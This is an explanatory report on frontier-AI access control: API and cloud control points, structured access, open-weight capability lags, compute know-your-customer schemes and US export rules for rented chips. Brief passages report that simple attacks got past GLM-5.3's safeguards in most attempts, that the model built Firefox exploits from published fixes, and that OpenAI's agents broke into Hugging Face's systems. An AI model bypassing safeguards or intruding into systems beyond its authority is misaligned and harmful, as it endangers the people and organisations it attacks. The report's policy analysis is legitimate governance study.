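# Who controls access to frontier AI once models and methods have spread

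## How does a frontier model reach its users, and who stands in between?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most people who use one never hold a copy. They type a request into an application, which passes it on to other companies' systems, and computers in a data centre work out the answer. At several places along the way, called control points, someone can refuse the request, monitor it, attach conditions to it or cut the user off. Control points matter because the methods for building powerful models spread beyond their first developers (researchers call this diffusion), and a developer that cannot keep a method secret for long may still be able to decide whom it serves.

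### Weights, training and inference

A model is a very large set of numbers called weights, which are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units in a neural network. The network passes data through layers of these units. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computing power and more human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

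The expensive training process produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Anyone who has these files and enough suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training. Running the model is called inference, and it happens every time somebody asks a question. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights and lets others use the model only as a service, and open-weight if anyone may download the weights.

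A finished product contains more than a model's weights. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests or answers. The filters are separate from the weights, so a copy of the weights does not include them.

Access depends mostly on inference, the running of a trained model, but rules on computing power mostly cover training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order, and Britain's emerging code of practice. All three focus on the computing power used to train a model, and none places a duty on anyone who runs it.

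### One request, from account to chip

A programmer can use Anthropic's Claude models through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. The programmer first signs in to an account. If an employer pays for the account, GitHub requires the employer's administrator to enable Claude Fable 5 before the programmer can use it. Copilot then assembles the prompt, typically with some of the surrounding code, and GitHub runs it through its own filters for harmful or offensive content.

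Next, Copilot calls an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model that someone else runs. The request carries a credential that identifies the paying customer, GitHub. The company running the model therefore sees one large account, which may represent many people, unless the application passes along information about them. In *Safety best practices*, a guide for companies that build on its models, OpenAI recommends sending a "safety identifier", a scrambled version of a username or email address that stays the same across requests without revealing who the person is. OpenAI does not require this. Some applications also send their requests through a gateway, a service that connects them to several developers at once. A gateway that sells access to models it does not own is called a reseller. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how one gateway forwards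 the identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

GitHub gets Claude from Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. AWS and Google Cloud are cloud platforms, which rent out computing power and often sell other companies' models as well. Whichever supplier takes the request, routing software assigns it to a pool of servers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's 2025 account of faults in its service, describes in unusual detail what happens there. The models are too large for one chip, so Anthropic splits each across tens of chips or more. Together the chips calculate a probability for every possible next word, the software draws one word at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The answer then travels back through the same companies and filters.

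How much a fault affects users can depend on the path their requests take. In August 2025 a routing error began sending some requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers. In the worst hour it affected 16% of that model's requests. The share peaked at 0.18% on AWS's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic was slow to find the cause, partly because its privacy rules limit when engineers may look at users' conversations. So a company can run every server on the path and still see little of what passes through them, because it has chosen to limit its own access.

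### Three routes to the user

When a developer sells its own service, it controls the accounts, the API, the filters and the operation of the servers, even if it rents the machines. Only the application may belong to another company, and developers often provide their own, such as a chat product.

When a closed model is sold through a cloud platform, users get the same model they would get from its developer, but the developer may not be able to see how they use it. AWS, for example, sells access to models through a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers the model and Bedrock then copies it into accounts that only the Bedrock team can enter. The developer still owns the model but has no access to the logs, prompts or answers.

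This division of responsibilities is a business arrangement, though, and the companies can change it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a second way to buy Claude from the same cloud, in which Anthropic runs the models, sets the limits on use and processes the data, while AWS checks the customer's identity and sends the bill. Either company could therefore be overseeing a firm that "uses Claude on AWS".

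Other companies can serve an open-weight model without involving its developer. Copilot also offers Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. GitHub and Microsoft run it on their own infrastructure in the United States, and Moonshot receives neither prompts nor answers. GitHub warns that the model may be less aligned than the others on offer, and applies its usual filters. Here GitHub and Microsoft act as a hosting provider, a company that runs open-weight models for customers. A hosting provider can do most of what a developer does with its own API, but it doesn't have exclusive control of the model. A customer it turns away can go to another host, or rent servers and load the weights itself.

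Running a model directly on rented machines removes control points that a managed service provides. AWS gives organisations tools to restrict their staff's use of DeepSeek's open-weight models, but these tools cover models deployed through AWS's managed services, not those that someone imports or runs directly on a rented machine. A user who runs the weights on their own hardware needs no host. The main control point left is then the site that offers the download, and the NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, pointed out in 2024 that control there does not reach copies already made.

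Ansari distinguishes between the developer, the deployer who serves the model, the end user and the person who modifies it, any of whom might break the rules. Someone who retrains an open-weight model can remove any safeguards its developer trained into it. A filter that a hosting provider runs outside the model can keep working after such retraining, but only while the user stays with that host.

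### Refuse, watch, set conditions, withdraw

The holder of a control point can do four things, and all of them are familiar from ordinary life.

To refuse is to decline service at the outset, as a shop assistant does when a fifteen-year-old tries to buy beer. A company can refuse a customer or a single request. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes refusing a single request. If the system detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, AWS may block that request and return an error. To refuse a customer, a company has to know who the customer is. A duty to find that out before serving anyone is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a term from banking.

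Watching means monitoring use as it happens, as a bank scans card payments for fraud. Who does it depends on how the user reaches the model. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS stores all traffic on Bedrock for up to 30 days for automated checks, and its staff may read what the checks flag (some customers have an exemption until the end of 2026). Anthropic does not receive any of this traffic. But GitHub warns Copilot users of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic retains their prompts and outputs.

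Setting conditions means serving people only on certain terms. On Bedrock, a customer who wants a Claude Fable model must first change a setting to permit human review by AWS. AWS's *Data retention* explains that requests otherwise fail, and that AWS carries out the review because the model's developer requires it as a condition of access. Anthropic applies extra rules on data retention, safety review and access to any model it labels a "Covered Model", wherever the model is sold. AWS (2026) mentions this label in its launch notice for Claude Fable 5.1. A developer can impose terms on users it cannot see, provided that the cloud platform enforces them.

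To withdraw access is to end it for someone who already has it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how OpenAI does this for GPT-5. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning by email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model. It can also block one person's safety identifier without affecting the rest of the organisation, but this has little effect if the application lets the same person return under a new identifier. OpenAI cannot currently reverse such a block.

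The table shows who can do what. "See" means what the holder could see under its usual arrangements, whether or not its staff look at it.

| Control point | Who holds it | What the holder can see | What the holder can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and its user accounts | Application maker (GitHub); the employer's administrator in part | The login; prompts and answers | One person, one request, or one model for a whole organisation |
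| Gateway or reseller | Intermediary (Vercel) | The application behind a request; the traffic it forwards | Requests that pass through it |
| Developer's own API | Developer (OpenAI, Anthropic) | The paying customer; prompts and answers, within its privacy terms; end users only through identifiers | A request, an identifier or an organisation |
| Closed model on a cloud platform | Cloud platform (AWS with Bedrock) | The customer's account; prompts and answers where its rules allow storage | A request, a model or the whole account |
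| Terms of sale to a cloud platform | Developer (Anthropic) | No prompts or logs | Sales on terms it has not agreed to; no individual request |
| Hosted open-weight model | Hosting provider (GitHub and Microsoft for Kimi) | Its customers, their prompts and answers | Use on its own servers |
| Rented machines | Cloud platform | Who pays, for which machines and for how long; normally not the prompts | The rental |
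| Download site | Site operator (Hugging Face) | Downloads, and accounts where it asks for a login | Further downloads from the site |

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the idea behind these arrangements. Until then, the debate about dangerous AI research had mostly been about which code, models and findings to publish. Shevlane thought publishing only some of the research was a poor way to govern a technology with both good and bad uses. A person who knows enough to use a model for good usually knows enough to misuse it, so there is no right amount to disclose. The chapter's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output. They published the model without the last piece of code, which produces the text. Users who found substitute code online could use the full model, and the others could not generate any text.

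Shevlane's solution is to treat a model as a tool that its owner can lend, as well as a piece of information. OpenAI was already doing this with GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through a web page or an API. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as picking keywords out of a text, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could also monitor compliance and change the rules later.

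Shevlane divides the necessary restrictions into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from altering the model, or building their own version, to get around the use controls. The division has held up well, but reproduction has turned out to be hard to prevent. Shevlane suggested a cap on the number of queries as a check on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another in order to copy its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. A cap that still leaves room for ordinary business would hardly notice 1,000 queries. (The method does need a capable model to start from, and it cannot by itself push past the model it copies.)

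One objection to structured access is that it gives developers a great deal of power. Shevlane has two replies. First, governments could set the rules and leave companies to apply them, as they do with shops that sell alcohol. Second, open release spreads power less than it appears to, because it lets each person use the model but gives nobody a say over how others use it. The second reply seems right, if incomplete. The first describes a possible arrangement that is mostly absent from the examples above, where OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS both wrote and enforced the terms. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control, the kind listed in the table above, is the ability to monitor or stop a system. Institutional control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and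 time to decide to use that ability.

"Access" is too coarse a word. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides it into the aspect of the model on offer (such as its outputs, weights or training data), the style of access, and the group that gets it. Styles include sampling (sending prompts and reading the answers), inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying. Groups range from a company's own staff through government institutes, auditors and researchers to the general public. A developer might let the public sample a model, business customers fine-tune it remotely, and an auditor inspect its internals, all without publishing the weights.

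Kembery and colleagues prefer this to a single scale from closed to open, because risk need not rise evenly along such a scale and because one kind of access can be used to gain another. For example, researchers have extracted part of a commercial model's weights through its ordinary interface. Kembery and colleagues also admit that there is little evidence on how much risk or benefit each style adds, so anyone setting the terms must rely largely on judgement.

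Two later proposals show why it helps to distinguish styles of access from groups of users. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three depths of access for one group, outside evaluators, ranging from prompts and minimal information to the model's internals with comprehensive documentation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) instead matches groups to models of different strength. Anonymous users would get deliberately limited models, registered users stronger ones, and only vetted organisations models at or near the frontier. Commercial practice in 2026 is looser than that, at least for Claude Fable 5. An ordinary business can use it through Copilot once an administrator switches it on, and the model's extra conditions apply to every customer.

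## Why would control move from the models to the ways of reaching them?

A developer that keeps its weights private controls access to its own model, but not to the models that competitors build later. If competitors match it within months and some of them publish their weights, secrecy protects a capability only for a while. Some researchers therefore want governments to pay more attention to how people reach and run models, and not only to which models exist. Put together, their reasoning runs like this:

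1. Capabilities spread from the first developer to others within months.
2. Nobody can reverse the spread afterwards.
3. Three things stay scarce anyway: computing power for inference on a large scale, the newest models, and integration into the daily work of businesses.
4. Governments can identify and regulate the companies that hold these scarce things.
5. Control should therefore attach to those companies and their services.

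Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue for much of this move in *Position*, and most of them work at Google DeepMind, a leading developer. They point out that a model's abilities no longer depend only on its training. Users can get better results by spending more computing power on each answer, surrounding the model with tools, or giving it restricted data. Developers can't foresee all of this when they test a model before release. Goemans and colleagues would therefore add rules for cloud platforms, for the organisations that provide models, and for the systems that others build on top. They would also keep the rules on models, so "shift" slightly overstates their proposal.

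### How far behind are open-weight models?

Two figures from late 2026 give quite different answers: about three months overall, and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores older and newer models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and 93 days before December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers of closed models may have had private models at these levels earlier, which would make their real lead longer.

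The cybersecurity figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, which has a version of its capabilities index for that field alone. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). Some models' scores rest on only a few tests, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief*.

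Part of the difference arises because both lags are counted up to the day of writing, so they grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. At that point, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been out for a month, and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, for about two. Counted to the day the weights came out, the lags shrink to about two months overall and four or five in cybersecurity, so a real difference remains.

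The kind of task probably explains some of the rest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Its overall estimate of the lag, four to seven months, was shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models from most of 2025.

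Public test questions may also make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to.

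Other overall measures fall in between. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. By all these measures, capabilities spread within months. That spread depends on companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai continuing to publish their weights, which falling costs alone don't guarantee. Some followers may also depend on distillation from the leaders' models, which the leaders are trying to stop.

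### Why followers catch up but leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how both can happen at once. Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on computing power for training. The price of chips determines how many operations the money buys, *b = f_h(i)*. The quality of the algorithms then determines how well the model performs, *p = f_a(b)*. Together:

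*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions improve over time. A fixed budget therefore buys a better model each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Equally, a fixed level of performance costs less each year. This is the access effect, and it lets more developers reach that level. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. (Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.)

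The biggest spenders also benefit from the performance effect, so they tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else gets them later.

Whether the leaders' advantage helps with safety depends on what a government is trying to control. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government with a frontier target wants to oversee whichever models are most advanced at the time, so it can concentrate on a few very large developers. A government with a fixed-capability target wants to keep people from getting, say, a model that could help a novice attack a power grid. That becomes harder every year, and the model can still do harm after better ones appear. Toner thinks a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years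 later.

The cost of running models is falling as well. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $7.70 after one year and about $0.59 after two.

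The price falls fastest when a level of performance has just been reached. On average it drops 47% in three months, which would take the $100 task to $53. For a newly reached level it drops 66%, to $34. After two years, the rate slows to 32% a quarter. So by the time an open-weight model catches up, the same work may already cost much less than it did at first.

Cheaper use weakens control when the cheap option is also open-weight, as it often is. In AISI's tests, one full run at the simulated company network cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which did not get as far. A lower price alone doesn't weaken control. In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, the cost per question on a science test fell 725-fold in under 18 months, but OpenAI made both the expensive model and the cheap one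 and could have refused a customer at either price.

### Can anyone reverse the spread?

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up control over who uses them, and AISI regards that loss as permanent. Weights can also leak, as Meta's Llama did online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*).

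Attackers may not need to retrain GLM-5.3 to stop it refusing harmful requests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers wrote for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so they had an interest in the comparison. However, AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder it when it tested open-weight models.

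The second premise therefore seems right for any model whose weights are public. Governments can still try to limit later downloads and hosted copies, but the US government, for one, has taken model weights off its export control list. Access through an API is reversible because a company can close an account the same day, and this difference is a large part of the case for controlling access.

### What stays scarce?

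Computing power is heavily concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. New capacity is doubling every nine months, but few companies own much of it.

This only helps against uses that need a lot of computing power. Running a million AI workers takes data centres, but a single cyberattack may not. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, using about $1,000 of computing power for each. A limit low enough to prevent that would also catch many ordinary customers.

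Extra inference can also make up for a weaker model. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Inference is therefore more worth controlling, because more of a model's ability now depends on it. But somebody with money and an open-weight model can also close part of the gap without waiting for a better model.

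The newest models stay scarce for as long as their developers keep improving them. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index that Raschka used, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as always catching up, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could gain a further edge by training on user feedback. If so, control of access would both depend on the lead and help to maintain it, since only a company with many users gets much feedback.

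Business integration is the weakest of the three. The idea is that a company that has built its work around a model can't easily switch, which gives the model's supplier some power over the company. But NYU DRI's *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* points out that most customers need a model that is affordable and easy to adapt, not the most advanced one, and open-weight models can often meet that need. Switching is just as hard for a company that has built on open weights, but no supplier can take the model away. Integration therefore creates a control point only where the customer uses a closed model or depends on someone else's servers.

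### Can governments regulate the companies that hold it?

A government can find a large data centre more easily than a copied file, and the company that runs it usually has an address, a bank account and something to lose. The technical means of control also partly exist. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products.

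These tools work best when the company running the model wants them to work. Ansari rates none of the twenty tools as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Inference customers are also harder to check than training customers. A customer who trains a large model rents a lot of equipment for a long time, while a company that serves a model receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software.

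Governments don't know where all the chips are, either. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips were smuggled through Malaysia to China. So the fourth premise holds for large companies that operate openly in countries willing to regulate them. The premise therefore covers most of the closed models in use, but not the people governments worry about most.

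### What can people do with the extra months?

Toner calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During that time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. People can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread a little or by recognising a dangerous capability earlier, for example by testing whether models are close to helping novices make a biological weapon.

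A restricted release gives selected defenders a model before most attackers can use one like it. Most attackers have to wait for an open-weight equivalent, so the defenders have roughly as long as that equivalent takes to appear, provided the developer doesn't open the model to everyone sooner. If the developer instead releases the model to everyone from the start, attackers and defenders get it on the same day, and only the safeguards hold the attackers back.

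Defenders can't spend all of this time finding and repairing flaws. The last column of the table shows how much remains if they need one month to get access and start work, and their finished fixes take another month to reach users. These two months are an assumption, and large organisations may well take longer.

| Measure of the lag | Months before an open-weight equivalent | Months left for finding and repairing flaws |
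|---|---|---|
| Overall, on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro came out (Raschka) | About 2 | Almost none |
| Overall, on December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | About 3 | About 1 |
| Overall, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity, in the month GLM-5.3 came out (from Epoch AI's scores) | 4 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Cybersecurity, AISI's tests | 4 to 7 | 2 to 5 |
| Cybersecurity, in October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 | 4 to 5 |

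The overall figures may somewhat understate the buffer. Raschka counts from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, but a restricted release gives defenders the model before then. It also leaves competitors with fewer outputs to copy.

There has already been one real test. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived, and they named GLM-5.3 as an example. But GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, so the defenders' head start had perhaps not quite run out.

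Repairing a flaw can help attackers until the repair reaches users. Ament and colleagues' attacks on Firefox all began with security fixes that its maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaw from each fix. Defenders who find thousands of flaws therefore also have to get the repairs to users quickly.

Preparation can go well beyond software. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability without changing who has it, and they divide it into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For example, criminals can use AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into giving away passwords. Whichever model the criminals use, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise such emails, and put some false documents on its servers so that thieves can't trust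 what they have stolen.

Toner's examples for biology include screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. Many such projects take years, so a buffer of a few months is too short for them. Toner admits that the strategy could fail if AI advances very fast.

### Objections

Someone who favours containment could accept all of these figures and still think even a few months are worth having. Toner would agree, but objects to trying to contain a capability indefinitely, because as the necessary equipment got cheaper, a government would have to watch more and more people and would succeed less and less often. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, reaches a similar result with an economic model in which people seek a capability when it is worth more to them than it costs. Controls raise the cost and deter those who were nearly indifferent. As the underlying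 cost falls, more people seek the capability, and enforcement may eventually cost more than a government can sustain.

Sytsma's analysis also complicates the case for shifting control to access. Sytsma groups rules on access to cloud computing with export controls, as tools that gain only limited time. If the aim is to keep people away from a fixed capability, controlling access becomes less effective over time, much as containment does. It keeps working only where the thing being controlled is continually renewed, as the newest models are. Sytsma would use the time gained to protect the other inputs an attacker needs, since those may stay scarce after the models have spread.

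Controlling access also can't stop people from running open weights on their own machines, and a single attack may need only about $1,000 of computing power. Toner notes that chip export controls can't stop anyone from putting eight chips in a basement, although they can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

Companies can still partly control access to the strongest open-weight models. These models need expensive servers when they first come out, so most people who want to use one must rent machines or go through a hosting provider, and those companies can refuse them. Once similar abilities fit on a home computer, only defences against misuse remain. Open-weight models can help with defence too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into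 its systems. A critic in the same article answers that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

The hardest objection to answer, which Shevlane tried to address, is that controlling access gives a few companies and states too much power. It may also make those companies harder to regulate. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, warns that a monopoly at any layer of the AI industry could weaken the government's power if one provider became too big to fail. Having many providers would make the government less dependent on any one of them, but access would be harder to control.

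Diffusion limits this power somewhat, because a company that refuses a customer today can usually withhold a capability only until an open-weight equivalent appears. That helps a hospital that needs a tool to read scans much more than a trading firm whose rivals have the newest model. Pilz and colleagues note that where AI systems compete directly, as in trading or law, even a small lead can bring very large rewards. Publishing all the weights wouldn't remove the imbalance either, because most of the world's computing power would still be in one country. People elsewhere could download the best models but would lack the machines to run them at scale.

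## What can be controlled where computing power is rented?

Organisations that run an open-weight model without owning servers rent them from a compute provider. These providers range from AWS and Google Cloud to firms in Malaysia or Brazil that own a single building full of American chips. A provider doesn't need to know anything about the model, because the customer chooses what software to load.

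### What a provider can tell from the bill

A provider knows who opened the account, how the customer pays, and which chips it rents, how many and for how long. That is enough to work out the most computing the customer can have done. Suppose a customer rents *n* chips, each with a top speed of *p* operations per second, and uses a fraction *u* of that speed for *t* seconds. The total number of operations is then:

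*C = n × p × u × t*

The invoice gives the number of chips *n*, their peak speed *p* and the rental time *t*. Only *u*, the fraction of peak speed the chips achieve, is uncertain. It can't exceed 1, and 0.4 is a reasonable guess for a large training run. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second, so a thousand of them can do at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days and would probably do about 10²⁴.

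Network traffic and power use can help a cloud provider tell what kind of work a customer is running. In training, thousands of chips work in step on one model. They exchange a lot of data with each other, send little outside the group, and draw a lot of power for weeks. Chips that answer users' requests, which is called inference, work in smaller separate groups, and their load rises and falls with the time of day. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers can use such data, most of which they already have, to distinguish large-scale training from inference without reading anything confidential.

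The provider can't tell from any of this what the work is for. A model that summarises medical records and one that writes fraudulent emails can produce identical bills. The provider also can't see who its customer's customers are, and it doesn't know who owns the customer unless it asks.

### Know your customer

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require providers to verify who their customers are, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. The requirement would apply only above a certain amount of computing power. The government would set that threshold high enough to exempt developers who are nowhere near the frontier, and would adjust it as the technology changed.

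Egan and Heim saw two advantages in controlling rentals rather than chip sales. A provider can suspend a rental at any time, whereas a seller can't take a chip back. A government could also limit the amount rented, for example by letting a foreign university rent a few hundred chips but not ten thousand.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (Egan is one of them) later described four roles for providers:

- A securer protects customers' models and its own infrastructure from theft and attack.
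- A record keeper stores information about customers and their use that a government may need. KYC belongs here.
- A verifier checks whether a customer's account of its work is true, for instance whether a training run was as small as the customer declared.
- An enforcer restricts or cuts off a customer that has broken the rules.

Providers have commercial reasons to protect their machines, and they already know how to cut off customers who don't pay. Verification would be the biggest change, because it requires providers to assess what their customers are doing.

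*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes KYC among eleven mechanisms for a much more drastic purpose, halting large training runs worldwide. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. Al Ramiah and colleagues think that enforcement without later verification invites evasion, so they would combine customer checks with a global register of chips and checks on the chips' location after sale.

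### How US rules reached rented chips

For years, US export law covered chips but not their use over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. It said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover cloud computing capacity, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

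In November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed part of this gap. Since then, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other countries, even if the company operates elsewhere. The regulation gives the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider abroad. Such a provider could no longer buy advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia unless the seller had a licence, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian firm.

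In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud computing. American providers and foreign resellers of their services would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and collect details such as addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. American providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an order that Donald Trump signed in January 2021, and the training reports on one that Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The 2021 order remained in force, but on its own it placed no duty on providers.

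A week earlier, the Biden administration had issued a broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended chip licensing worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country and the buyer. It also created an export control category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models.

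The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but left it formally in place for another 18 months. The rule had moved part of the 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies into a different section, and companies asked whether that part still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

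In January 2026, the US government introduced a form of know-your-customer (KYC) check for rented chips as part of its rules on selling chips to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the government began to consider licences for selling China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security required the organisation receiving the chips to screen out unauthorised remote users. Applicants also had to list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

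### The rule of November 2026, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on chips. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI.)

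The main change is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It works like this:

1. It covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. Putting a covered American chip into a foreign-made machine does not take it out of the rule.
2. Anyone who exports these goods, sends them on from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within one needs a licence if they know that the goods will go to a certain kind of data centre.
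3. A data centre is of that kind if it serves, or plans to serve, companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The data centre itself can be in any foreign country.
4. The computing power it provides to them must exceed 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's power. Linked data centres count as one.
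5. Middlemen count too. The licence requirement applies if, for example, the shipper knows that a Singaporean customer is training a model for a Chinese company, helping with that training, or providing the company with models.
6. If a data centre starts serving such companies above the threshold after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence. No chip has to cross a border.
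7. A data centre that was already doing this before the rule's publication has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. If it carries on without one, it may "face future export restrictions".

Robinson (2026), in *Commerce makes overseas data centers answer for who rents their advanced chips*, explains that "know" here includes awareness of a high probability, and that a shipper who avoids the facts can still be treated as knowing. Shippers are expected to collect each data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply them, the bureau presumes the shipper knows, unless the shipper resolves the doubt.

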